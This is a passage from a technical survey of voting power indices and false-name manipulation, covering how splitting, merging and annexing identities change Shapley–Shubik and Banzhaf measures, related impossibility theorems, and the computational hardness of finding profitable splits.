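All these figures are calculated as if the controller's identities made their decisions separately. Under the absolute Banzhaf index, each voter in effect votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. Eight such voters would all vote the same way with probability 1/128, but eight identities with one controller always do.

The Shapley–Shubik index allows for some agreement among voters. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) recounts Philip Straffin's 1977 theorem that the index equals a voter's chance of being decisive when everyone votes yes with the same probability p, drawn at random between 0 and 1. When p is close to 0 or 1, nearly everyone agrees. Under this model, eight given voters vote alike with probability 2/9, much more often than eight fair coins land alike. But p is the same for all eleven voters, so the controller's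 identities are no more likely to agree with each other than with outsiders.

*An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) considers a related model in which voters declare their votes in random order and the pivotal voter settles the result. It reports that a voter's chance of being pivotal equals the Shapley–Shubik index exactly when all voting patterns with the same number of yes votes are equally likely. Eleven voters can produce eight yes votes in 165 ways. If one controller directs eight of the eleven, only one of those patterns can occur, the one in which its identities vote yes and the three outsiders vote no.

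*Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) calls the "total influence" of a group of separate voters a "rather meaningless" concept, because it adds up the probabilities of events that can happen together. The absolute total of 1.97 is a sum of this kind. If eleven single-vote players toss coins to choose their votes, a player is decisive only when the result is six to five, and then all six voters on the larger side are decisive at once. At least three of those six must belong to the controller. The total of 1.97 is the average number of the controller's identities that are decisive in a vote, and at least one of them is decisive in only 45 per cent of votes. The controller actually decides every vote, so neither figure is close to measuring its power correctly.

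Felsenthal and Machover deliberately ignore affinities between voters. They want to measure the power that members derive from the voting rule itself, behind a "veil of ignorance" about who likes whom, and they use the result as a benchmark for judging whatever is known about actual behaviour. This is reasonable for someone designing a council without knowing who will sit on it. It suits the enforcer of a cap much less well, because the enforcer needs to detect common control of several members.

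However, votes that move together do not prove common control, because real electorates depart from coin-tossing even without false identities. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) used data from US and European elections to test the assumption that all voting patterns are equally likely, and rejected it. Under that assumption, the chance of casting a decisive vote falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters n grows, but in the data it fell roughly in proportion to 1/n.

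A voting game specifies the quota and the weights but not who controls each account, which an enforcer needs to know. If eleven accounts have one vote each and the quota is six, they could belong to eleven independent actors with equal influence, or one actor could control eight of them and leave the other three voters powerless. Any formula that uses only the quota and the weights must give the same answer in both cases.

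### Treating a known bloc as one player

If the enforcer knows who belongs to the bloc, the simplest fix is to merge its members into a single player. The eleven single votes then become [6; 8, 1, 1, 1] again, and the bloc has an index of 1 on all three measures. Merging the 51 accounts likewise returns the investor's index to 1.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen developed a version in 1977 that also gives each member a value. It starts from a division of all players into groups, called "a priori unions", and applies the Shapley value, the general form of the Shapley–Shubik index, first between the unions and then within them. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, give the formula. Let player i belong to a union with s members, and let there be m unions in all. For any set T of other unions, let Q be all the players in them. The Owen value of i is the sum, over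 every such T and every subset K of i's fellow members, of

[|T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m!] × [|K|! (s − |K| − 1)! / s!] × [v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K)].

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the unions in T come before i's union in a random ordering of the unions. The second is the probability that exactly the members in K come before i within the union. The third is 1 if i is pivotal at that point and 0 otherwise. The value is an average over only the orderings in which the members of each union appear consecutively.

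In the example, the controller's eight identities form one union and each of the three outsiders forms its own. The eight stand together in 4! × 8! = 967,680 of the 39,916,800 orderings, or about 2.4 per cent. One of the eight is pivotal in all of these, because at most three votes come before them and they then add eight in a row. The union's total is therefore 1, and each identity has 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, which now exceeds the 10 per cent cap. But if the rules allowed half votes, the controller could use sixteen identities with 6.25 per cent each. So the enforcer has to apply the cap to the union's total, even when using the Owen value.

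Adding up the members' values does not work with the Banzhaf index. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) cites a Banzhaf counterpart that Owen published in 1981. This counterpart gives equal weight to every set of outside unions and every subset of the player's own union. Since each outsider here is a union of its own, those combinations are the same groups that the plain index counts, so each identity still has 0.246 and the total is still 1.97. The enforcer must instead compute the bloc's index in the game played between the unions, known as the quotient game, where the bloc is a single player.

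All of these methods take the list of unions as given. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) states that the Owen value assumes it is known how the agents have divided themselves into unions. If every player is listed as its own union, the Owen value equals the Shapley value, so each member of an undetected bloc still gets 1/11.

An enforcer may be able to link only some of the identities. If it treats s linked identities as one player in the game with eleven single votes, that player has a Shapley–Shubik index of s/(12 − s), for s up to 6.

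| Identities linked, out of eight | Index of the linked group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.714 |
| 6 or more | 1 |

Even partial knowledge of which identities are linked is very useful here. Linking two is enough to show that the actor exceeds the cap, and linking six shows that it has complete control. A later section covers ways to find such links. Mistakes are also serious, since an enforcer who wrongly linked six strangers would conclude that they were a single dictator.

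Even a correct list does not show who holds the bloc's power. In *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, Leech and Leech (2004) measure a member's power as the product of two absolute Banzhaf indices, the member's index within the bloc and the bloc's index in the whole body. A controller with eight false identities has a power of 1 × 1 = 1. Suppose instead that eight independent people, with one vote each, agree to decide by majority and then vote as a bloc. Each is decisive within the bloc when exactly four of the other seven vote yes, which has a probability of 35/128, so each has a power of 0.273 × 1 = 0.273. That is slightly more than the 0.246 each had alone, even though the bloc's index of 1 is below the members' earlier sum of 1.97. Felsenthal and Machover prove that such an alliance can benefit all its members even when its index is below the sum of their separate indices. The voting record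 cannot distinguish the alliance from the controller, since in both cases eight votes always go the same way.

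## Can any measure withstand both splitting and merging?

The opposite of splitting is merging, in which an actor combines identities or takes over someone else's votes. If splitting raises an actor's total measured power in one game, merging those identities back together in the resulting game lowers it. To remove both incentives, a measure would have to give an actor the same total however the actor divides its votes among identities.

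### Taking over another player's votes

In annexation, where one player takes over another's votes, only the annexing player's power matters. Extra votes should not make a player weaker, and under the Shapley–Shubik index they never do. Aziz and colleagues prove this by taking any ordering in which player i is pivotal, deleting the annexed player j, and giving j's votes to i. The players ahead of i still fall short of the quota, and i still brings them up to it. Each ordering of the smaller game comes from n orderings of the larger one, one for each position j could have held, so the share of orderings in which i is pivotal cannot fall. They also prove that annexing a heavier player always gives at least as much power as annexing a lighter one.

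Neither statement is true of the normalised Banzhaf index. If the player with six votes in [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] takes over a one-vote player's vote, the game becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1].

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annexer, normalised Banzhaf | 33/69 (0.478) | 17/36 (0.472) |
| Annexer, Shapley–Shubik | 0.524 | 0.533 |
| Annexer, absolute Banzhaf | 33/64 (0.516) | 17/32 (0.531) |
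| Player with five votes, absolute Banzhaf | 31/64 (0.484) | 15/32 (0.469) |
| All single-vote players together, absolute Banzhaf | 5/64 (0.078) | 4/32 (0.125) |

The annexer's absolute index rises, but so do those of the remaining small players. Each small player is pivotal only for the group made up of the largest player and all the other single-vote players, which was one of 64 possible groups before the annexation and is one of 32 after it. The sum of all the absolute indices therefore grows by 4.3 per cent while the annexer's index grows by 3.0 per cent, so the annexer's share of the sum falls.

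Felsenthal and Machover call this the bloc paradox, and their simplest example for this index had 13 players. They think an index with this paradox cannot be a valid measure of a player's share of the spoils. Of the measures of that share they know, only the Shapley–Shubik index avoids the paradox.

Aziz and colleagues also found a game in which a player increases its normalised Banzhaf index more by annexing the smaller of two players. In [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], the first player can raise its index from 0.286 to 0.400 by annexing the other player with three votes, or to 0.412 by annexing the player with two. Annexing the larger player would give it a higher absolute index (0.500 against 0.438), but would also leave the small players pivotal more often, which lowers its normalised index.

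Annexing one player can lower the annexer's normalised Banzhaf index, but by no more than half, and it never lowers the index if the annexed player is at least as heavy as the annexer.

### Merging two players

A voluntary merger must leave the bloc with at least as much power as its members had in total, or at least one of them loses. The Shapley–Shubik index does not guarantee this. When the two light players in [6; 2, 2, 1, 1] merged, their combined power fell from 1/2 to 1/3. It can also rise, as when three of five equal voters merge under majority rule and their total goes from 3/5 to 1.

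Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, studied a condition that rules out both changes, at least for pairs. The condition, 2-efficiency, requires that when players i and j merge, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values:

φ(ij) = φ(i) + φ(j).

The absolute Banzhaf index satisfies it. This is the earlier result that splitting a player in two doubles its pivotal cases, read backwards.

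Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, proved that the Banzhaf value, the general form of the absolute index, is the only value that satisfies both 2-efficiency and the condition that a player who adds the same fixed amount to every group receives exactly that amount. In a voting game, this second condition gives a value of 1 to a dictator and 0 to a player who is never pivotal. Lehrer had also assumed that players in identical positions get equal values, but Casajus showed that 2-efficiency already implies this. The result still holds when restricted to voting games in which two separate groups can never both win.

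Unanimity games show how requiring a merger to preserve two players' total value can determine every value. If two players must agree, merging them produces a dictator with a value of 1, so they have 1/2 each. If three must agree, merging any two produces the two-player game, so each pair must have a total of 1/2. The three pairs give three equations, and the only solution is 1/4 for each player. With four players, each pair must have a total of 1/4, so each player has 1/8. The same reasoning gives 1/2^(n−1) for each of n players, which is the absolute Banzhaf index.

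But three values of 1/4 add up to 3/4, and a dictator has 1. So the guarantee for pairs doesn't extend to larger mergers, or to splits into more than two identities. If one player in an n-player unanimity game splits into m identities, there are n + m − 1 players, each with an index of 1/2^(n+m−2). Multiplying by m and dividing by the original 1/2^(n−1) shows that the split multiplies the controller's total by

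m / 2^(m−1).

| Identities (m) | Controller's absolute total, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | about 1/51 |

The controller has a veto in every row. In other games the total rises. For example, a player who owned all three votes in a body with a quota of 2 raised their total from 1 to 3/2 by splitting into three.

Felsenthal and Machover explain why pairs are special. When two players merge, a third player's index can change, so the index of a bloc that adds members one at a time may not equal the sum of their original indices. In the three-player unanimity game, merging two players gives the pair 1/2 but also raises the third player's index from 1/4 to 1/2. In [4; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], where each player has 5/16, merging two players lowers a third player's index to 1/4, so a bloc of three has 7/8, while its members had a total of 15/16.

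Whether a real alliance looks sensible can depend on the choice of power index. In the 1990s the Council of Ministers of the European Union had 15 members and needed 62 of 87 votes to pass a proposal. The political scientists Lane and Mæland considered what would happen if Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece voted as a bloc.

| The four countries together | Voting separately | As one player |
|---|---|---|
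| Share of the votes | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.322 | 0.247 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | 0.325 | 0.356 |

Garrett and Tsebelis saw the fall in the normalised index as a reason to distrust power indices altogether, and asked why the four governments would form a bloc that reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the governments should care about their absolute influence. If the four set the bloc's position by a vote that any three could carry, each would have an absolute index of 0.133, compared with 0.113 for Italy, the strongest of the four, on its own.

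### Agreements that leave both names on the list

Two identities can also coordinate without merging. Haller (1994) studied two such agreements. Under a proxy agreement, one player acts for both and the other contributes nothing. Under an association agreement, as soon as either player joins a group, both count as members. Neither agreement changes the number of players, so both are good models of an actor who keeps several accounts open.

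Haller found that a proxy agreement can lower two players' combined Shapley–Shubik index in some weighted games. When each of n voters has one vote and the quota is strictly between 1 and n, a proxy agreement instead raises the pair's total from 2/n to 2/(n−1). An association agreement can weaken a pair even with equal votes if the quota is high enough. With eleven voters holding one vote each, a pair's total is 0.182 without an agreement. An association raises it to 0.200 at a quota of 6 but lowers it to 0.164 at a quota of 7.

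The pair's absolute Banzhaf total is the same whether they make a proxy agreement, form an association or do neither. Let b be the index the two would have if they merged. By 2-efficiency, their indices sum to b without any agreement. Under a proxy agreement, one has b and the other has 0. Under an association, each is pivotal when the other is absent and the two together would be pivotal for the rest of the group. These conditions have probabilities 1/2 and b, so each member has b/2. In *Collusion, quarrel, and the Banzhaf value*, Casajus (2014) proved that this kind of neutrality can replace 2-efficiency in singling out the Banzhaf value.

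### Values that have to add up to one

The absolute index achieves this stability for pairs because its values do not have to add up to a fixed total. An institution that divides a budget, however, needs shares that add up to the whole. Van den Brink (2009) proved in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* that no method can meet this requirement and remain neutral towards colluding pairs if it must also give nothing to players who contribute nothing.

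Small voting games show the same conflict when identities appear and disappear. Suppose a measure depends only on which groups win, has values that add up to 1, treats players in identical positions alike and gives nothing to players who are never pivotal. In [3; 1, 1, 1], each player has 1/3. If two of them merge, the game becomes [3; 2, 1]. Both remaining players have a veto and are in identical positions, so each has 1/2, and the merged pair's total falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Conversely, the player with weight 2 gains by splitting into two players with weight 1. But in [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], each player has 1/5, and three who merge become a dictator, which raises their total from 3/5 to 1.

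Every index of this type therefore rewards splitting in some games and merging in others. This applies to the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices, and to any replacement that meets the same conditions.

Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, proved a similar impossibility for games in which groups earn money. Such a game lists what every possible group could earn by itself, and an allocation rule divides the earnings of the full group among the players. The theorem concerns balanced games, in which at least one division gives every group at least as much as it could earn alone. The set of such divisions is called the core. (A voting game is balanced only if somebody has a veto.)

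The theorem says that no rule on these games can satisfy all of the following:

- The rule divides the full group's earnings completely.
- It depends only on what each group can earn, and not on the players' names. This is anonymity, and it implies that players in identical positions receive the same amount.
- It is merging-proof, meaning that a merged player never receives more than its members received separately.
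- It is splitting-proof, meaning that a merged player never receives less than its members received separately.

The comparison of [3; 1, 1, 1] with [3; 2, 1] already proves this, since unanimity games are balanced. Knudsen and Østerdal's proof is longer, but it uses only games in which every player adds something to every group, so it also shows that the conflict does not depend on vetoes.

Their example has three players, here called A, B and C.

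| Group | Earnings |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 1 |
| C alone | 2 |
| A and B | 4 |
| A and C, or B and C | 3 |
| All three | 6 |

Suppose some rule meets all the conditions. Then mergers and splits never change a total, which determines what A, B and C must receive.

Merging A and B gives a two-player game in which the merged player earns 4 alone, C earns 2 alone, and both together earn 6. The same two-player game results from merging two players in a different game, where three identical players earn 2 each alone, 4 in pairs and 6 together. By anonymity, each of those three receives 2, so two of them merged receive 4. The merged player must therefore receive 4 in the two-player game, so A and B together receive 4 in the original game. Their positions are identical, so they get 2 each, and C gets the remaining 2.

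If B and C merge instead, the merged player earns 3 alone, A earns 1 alone, and both together earn 6. The same game arises when three of four identical players merge, if the four earn 1 each alone, 2 in pairs, 3 in threes and 6 together. Each of the four receives 1.5, so the merged player receives 4.5. B and C received only 2 + 2 = 4 before merging, so they gain by merging, which contradicts the assumption that the rule was merging-proof.

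All the games in this proof are convex, meaning that a player's contribution to a group never shrinks as the group grows. The conflict therefore remains even if the rule is applied only to convex games, where cooperation is especially easy to sustain.

### What survives when one condition goes

Giving every player an equal share prevents players from gaining by merging, but not by splitting. When k of n players merge, their combined share goes from k/n to 1/(n−k+1), which is never an increase. But equal shares are a very poor rule where identities are easy to create, because each name a player adds receives a full share.

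If a rule may reward merging, it can divide everything equally among the players who can earn the most alone. Splitting then only makes a player look weaker. Knudsen and Østerdal propose this rule as splitting-proof for balanced games in which separate groups never lose by joining forces. It also requires that every player can earn something alone. In a unanimity game nobody can, so everyone ties for first place and a player who splits receives two shares. No anonymous rule that divides the full amount is splitting-proof in unanimity games, because it must give every player an equal share.

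The two surviving rules are crude, and neither always respects the core. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that an anonymous rule which picks a core division in every balanced game is neither merging-proof nor splitting-proof. The merging half of the proof uses [3; 2, 1, 1], the simplest form of the game [51; 50, 49, 1]. The only core division gives everything to the heavy player, since the two light players compete to be its partner. If the light players merge, they gain a veto and hold the same position as the heavy player, so their combined share rises from nothing to a half.

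In convex games, the Dutta–Ray solution, which picks the most equal division in the core, is merging-proof. It counts a merged pair as one person when equalising payments, so players cannot get a larger share by merging. They can still gain by splitting. In a two-player unanimity game, the solution gives each player 1/2, but a player who splits in two gets 2/3 in total.

Knudsen and Østerdal also construct a splitting-proof core rule for convex games in which everyone can earn something alone. The rule orders the players by how much the full group would lose without each of them, smallest loss first, and pays each player the value it adds to the players before it. They leave open whether such a rule exists for all convex games. No anonymous rule does, because unanimity games are convex.

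Another approach is to restrict who can cooperate. Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, showed that his impossibility result no longer holds if players communicate through a network without cycles and only connected groups can form. That helps in a hierarchy, but not on a platform where any account can deal with any other.

### Dividing in proportion

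The remaining option is a rule that depends on something other than what groups can achieve. In van den Brink's setting, where the list of players is fixed, any rule that shares out everything, is neutral towards collusion and adds up across games must divide every total in the same fixed proportions, whatever the players contribute. A designer can base those proportions on the votes, money or computing power that each identity brings. When two identities merge, their proportions add up.

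Economists have studied this question most closely for bankruptcy, where an estate is too small to pay all the claims on it. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes the main rules. Under proportional division, a claimant with claim c receives c × E/C, where E is the estate and C is the sum of all claims. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than their claim. Constrained equal losses makes everyone lose the same amount, except that nobody's payment goes below zero.

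Suppose two people each claim 2 from an estate of 2, and one of them splits their claim between two names. The table also includes two rules from *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019), which is about payments to miners, the computer operators who maintain a blockchain such as Bitcoin.

| Rule | Share with one claim of 2 | Share with two claims of 1 |
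|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50% | 50% |
| Constrained equal awards | 50% | 67% |
| Constrained equal losses | 50% | 33% |
| Proportional to the square of the claim | 50% | 33% |
| Proportional to the square root of the claim | 50% | 59% |

Rules that favour small claims reward splitting, and rules that favour large ones reward merging. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) makes the same comparison for the equal-awards and equal-losses rules. As Zumer and colleagues recount, Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that, given a few standard conditions such as equal treatment of equal claims, proportional division is the only rule under which neither splitting nor merging ever changes the claimants' total award.

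Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for miners. They call a rule Sybil-proof if a miner can never raise its expected reward by dividing its computing power among several accounts. If the miners have m units of computing power in total and every account has one unit, equal treatment gives each account 1/m of the reward. Now suppose one miner holds h units in a single account. If that account received less than h/m, the miner would do better to split it into single units. If it received more, h separate miners with one unit each would do better to merge. To rule out both gains, the account must receive exactly h/m, and the same step works for each further miner in turn.

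This argument assumes that miners care only about their average reward. Bitcoin pays each reward in full to one randomly chosen miner, so a small miner can wait years for a payment. Chen and colleagues prove that if miners dislike risk, no rule that pays the whole reward to a single winner can withstand both splitting and merging, unless it never pays anyone. Suppose two equal accounts each win with probability q. Under a Sybil-proof rule, one account with their combined power wins with probability at least 2q. If its owners share the prize, each has at least twice the chance of winning half the money, which a risk-averse miner prefers. This fits the observation that most Bitcoin miners join pools. The problem goes away if the system pays every miner its exact share of each reward.

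### Why a stable total does not save a cap

Proportional division prevents the first of the two failures described at the start, but not the second. The investor who spread 40 per cent of a company's stock over ten accounts evaded a cap on this kind of measure.

Many other measures have the same weakness. If a measure's values are never negative, add up to 1 and are equal for identical identities, then an actor that splits into k identical identities gives each one a value of at most 1/k. Under any such measure, even an actor that controls everything can therefore satisfy a 5 per cent cap by splitting into twenty identical identities, provided that its holdings can be divided into twenty equal parts.

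This argument does not apply to the absolute Banzhaf index, because its values can add up to more than 1, but the same result still follows. In a company with 65 shares, each held in a separate account, and simple majority rule, each account has an absolute index of 0.099, regardless of how many accounts have the same owner.

Proportional measures also do not reflect what makes votes powerful. In the company with 101 shares, where one investor holds 51 and a rival holds 50, their vote shares are 50.5 and 49.5 per cent, although the rival can decide nothing. If the investor transfers one share to the rival, the two figures swap and the rival gains complete control. Vote shares also do not depend on the quota. The three players in [4; 2, 2, 2] and [6; 2, 2, 2] each have a third of the votes, but only in the second game can each of them block any proposal alone.

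This matters more in some voting bodies than in others. In the 15-member Council of Ministers, Germany had 11.5 per cent of the votes and a normalised Banzhaf index of 11.2 per cent, and Luxembourg had 2.3 per cent on both measures. The Council had many members and none was close to a majority, so vote shares were a good guide to relative power. Vote shares are least reliable when one or two actors hold large blocks of votes, which is also when a limit on power is most likely to be needed.

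## How hard is it to find a split that works?

A split can raise an actor's measured power or lower it, so an actor that wants a larger payout has to find one that raises it. If finding one took too much computation, an institution could divide money by a power index without worrying much about false names. Aziz and colleagues prove that the problem is very hard in the worst case and describe this as a barrier to manipulation. But their simple search of random games found a profitable split in nearly all of them.

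### Turning a division puzzle into a voting game

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work of solving it grows with the length of the input. They call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which there is a fast way to check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

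The hardness proof for splitting starts from Partition, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. For example, the list 1, 2, 3 can be divided this way because 1 + 2 = 3, but the list 2, 2, 2 can't. Checking a proposed division takes only addition, but a list of 100 numbers has about 2^99 possible divisions.

Aziz and colleagues turn any such list into a voting game. Each number, multiplied by 8, becomes the weight of a heavy player. Two light players have weights of 2 and 1, and the quota is three more than half of the heavy players' total weight.

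| List | Game | Can the list be divided evenly? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | [27; 24, 16, 8, 2, 1] | Yes |
| 2, 2, 2 | [27; 16, 16, 16, 2, 1] | No |

The player with two votes is deciding whether to split into two identities with one vote each. Any group of heavy players has a multiple of 8 votes, and half of all the heavy players' votes is a multiple of 4. A group without exactly half is therefore at least four votes above or below it. A group below half cannot reach the quota even with the three light votes, and a group above half has already won. So the light players have power only if the heavy players can be divided into two groups with equal votes. In the second game the light players have no power, and splitting cannot help.

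In the first game, the player with two votes is pivotal when it joins the other light player and either half of the heavy players. The split raises its Shapley–Shubik index from 1/12 to 1/10 and its normalised Banzhaf index from 1/12 to 2/23. Splitting raises both indices for every list that divides evenly. A method that could always determine whether a split helps would therefore solve Partition, so the splitting problem is NP-hard.

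(For the normalised Banzhaf index, the paper uses a slightly different game, which for the list 1, 2, 3 is [26; 24, 16, 8, 2]. The printed proof contains a counting error, because the split there leaves the total at 1/6. The game with two light players repairs it. After the split, the pivotal cases of the controller and of every heavy player double, while those of the other light player stay the same, so the controller's share rises.)

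### Comparing counts

The splitting problem may be harder than anything in NP, because even a proposed split is difficult to check. A player with a million votes could split into a million identities, and listing them would take far longer than writing down the game. Checking a split also requires calculating power indices, which means counting all the groups for which a player is pivotal.

Rey and Rothe (2014), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, used the complexity class PP ("probabilistic polynomial time") to determine the exact difficulty of several of these problems. PP covers questions about whether at least half of the candidate solutions work, whereas NP covers questions about whether at least one does. PP also includes questions about which of two counts is larger.

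The game [6; 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1] shows how splitting leads to such a comparison. If the player with three votes splits into three identities with one vote each, its absolute Banzhaf total rises from 32/128 to 33/128. In games of this form, the players with even weights together hold twice the quota, and the split helps exactly when more groups of these players fall two votes short of the quota than four votes short. Here three groups have four votes (each 4 alone, and 2 + 2) and two groups have two votes (each 2 alone), so the split helps. With a hundred players and thirty-digit weights, comparing two such counts can be as hard as any problem in PP.

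A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The table gives the known results for the three indices.

| Question | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a given merger raise the total? | PP-complete | PP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does a split into identities with given weights raise the total? | PP-complete | PP-complete | NP-hard |
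| Can some split into a given number of identities raise the total? | PP-hard | PP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does taking over one given player's votes raise the annexer's index? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard |

For the absolute Banzhaf index, merging two identities or splitting one into two never changes their total power, so the first three questions are hard only when at least three identities are involved. For the Shapley–Shubik index, these questions are already hard with two identities.

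PP is probably much larger than NP. In 1991, Seinosuke Toda proved that a machine with instant answers to PP questions could quickly solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with NP and is thought to get harder at each level. If any PP-hard problem were in NP, the hierarchy would collapse to NP, which researchers consider very unlikely.

A manipulator would most like to answer the third question in the table, but its exact difficulty is unknown. Rey and Rothe show that it is PP-hard and lies in a larger class, NP^PP, as long as the number of identities is not enormous compared with the size of the game. One can solve a problem in NP^PP by guessing a solution, here a list of weights, and checking it with a machine that solves PP problems.

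An earlier preprint by Rey and Rothe claimed that the question is PP-complete for any fixed number of identities. The proof relies on checking every split and treats the number of splits as manageable. But that number grows exponentially with the number of digits in the weight, and a thirty-digit weight can be split in two in more than 10^28 ways. The published version drops the claim.

### Adding and removing other players

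An actor can also change its measured power by changing who else is in the game. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024), in *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley–Shubik*, study whether adding at most k players from a list of outsiders with known weights can raise a particular player's index. They prove that deciding this is NP^PP-complete for both the Shapley–Shubik and the absolute Banzhaf index, as is deciding whether such additions can lower the index or keep it the same. In one of their examples, Poland might insist that Germany's power not increase when Ukraine joins the European Union.

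Adding players brings new votes into the game, while splitting a player only divides existing votes. The new players' power also counts as their own, whereas a splitter's total includes the indices of all its identities. A Sybil attack combines features of both, since it can add new votes that the attacker controls.

Deciding which players to remove can be equally hard. In the game [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1], a player with two votes has an absolute Banzhaf index of 1/4. If a player with three votes leaves, the index falls to 3/16, but if another player with two votes leaves, it stays at 1/4. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025) prove in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* that it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether removing at most k players can lower a given player's absolute Banzhaf index, or can keep it the same. They suggest that their technique might also settle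 the question about splitting, which was still open.

They also argue that NP-hardness gives no real protection, because modern software solves many large NP-hard problems, whereas NP^PP-hard problems are out of its reach. But all these theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, and a manipulator may need only an approximate answer in an ordinary case.

### What happened in random games

Aziz and colleagues tested this on the random games mentioned earlier, with up to 24 players and weights averaging 200. They drew each quota at random between zero and the total weight, then tried every way of dividing a player's votes between two identities in whole votes. A player with 200 votes has 100 such splits.

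In every setting tested, at least one split raised the player's total in more than 95.5 per cent of games under the Shapley–Shubik index and more than 92.5 per cent under the normalised Banzhaf index. These figures are slight underestimates because they exclude gains of 0.002 or less.

As under the Shapley–Shubik index, most individual splits did not help under the normalised Banzhaf index. Fewer than 45 per cent raised the actor's total, though the proportion ranged from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent between games. An actor that splits blindly will therefore probably lose power, but it can nearly always find a split that raises its total if it tests every two-way split first.

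Some actors don't need to search for a split that works. In [36; 10, 10, 10, 10, 8], any four of the five players can win, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/5. Three of the heavy players have 30 votes and need six more to reach the quota. If the player with eight votes splits into identities with five and three, three heavy players need both identities to win without the fourth. The splitter's total index rises to 4/15. Aziz and colleagues prove that this kind of split works in a family of games with high quotas, even where the player cannot calculate its own index.

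### Why the worst case rarely matters

The search was easy partly because the weights were small, which lets a computer calculate the indices exactly from a table of how many groups there are of each size and total weight. The computer starts with the empty group and updates the table as it adds each player. To find a player's index, it builds the table for everyone else and looks up the groups that fall short of the quota but would reach it if that player joined. A game with 24 players and 4,800 votes needs a table with roughly 115,000 entries. With thirty-digit weights, the table would need more than 10^30 entries, and the hardness proofs depend on weights of that kind.

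Large weights are less of an obstacle to a manipulator who accepts an estimate. To estimate a Shapley–Shubik index, a computer draws random orderings of the players and records how often the player is pivotal. The estimate is within ε of the true index with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of orderings is at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 26,500 random orderings, whether the body has ten members or ten thousand. Aziz and colleagues wanted an error of at most 0.001 with 99.999 per cent confidence, which takes about 6.1 million. The same method works for the Banzhaf index, with random groups in place of random orderings.

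To test a split, the manipulator estimates its original index and the indices of both parts. Each estimate can be off by ε, so an apparent gain of more than 3ε is very likely to be real, and a true gain of more than 6ε is very likely to be detected. A given split or merger is therefore hard to evaluate only when the change in power is too small for sampling to detect. This also holds in the games built from Partition, where the hard lists are those for which the light player has almost no power to gain. If the light player's index were even 1 per cent, about one random ordering in a hundred would reveal an even division of the heavy weights.

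The number of possible splits is a more serious obstacle. A player with 200 votes can split into two identities in 100 ways, into three in 3,333 ways and into ten in hundreds of millions of ways. Across all numbers of identities, there are about four trillion splits. Aziz and colleagues leave open whether, when weights are small, any method can always find a profitable split into any number of identities in reasonable time. The difficulty of the search may keep a manipulator from finding the best split, but a good one is enough. A player with a very large weight has too many splits to test one by one, even if it considers only two identities. It can test two-way splits at regular intervals, but nobody has proved that this will find a profitable split whenever one exists.

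An institution that pays its members according to a power index has to calculate or estimate that index. If the members know the weights and the quota, they can usually run the same calculation on a proposed split. Aziz and colleagues reply that the institution may have more computing power than its members. That gives some protection only if the calculation takes a lot of computing power, and estimating the index by sampling takes little. They themselves conclude that profitable splits are easy to find in practice and that institutions need other defences.

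### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many claims about how long hard problems must take. The hypothesis concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables makes a logical formula true. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time to solve this problem grows exponentially with n (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

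The results on splitting and merging still hold, because they show that one problem is at least as hard as others, and this does not depend on the hypothesis. The refutation also does not provide a fast method for NP-hard problems, because a running time can be less than exponential and still be too long to be practical. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than any exponential, but for n = 10,000 it is 2^100. However, any further claim that finding a profitable split must take exponential time has lost its support if it was based on the hypothesis.

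The new algorithm also counts a formula's solutions, which makes it relevant to PP as well as NP. But it doesn't help a manipulator in practice. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Splitting to get under a cap

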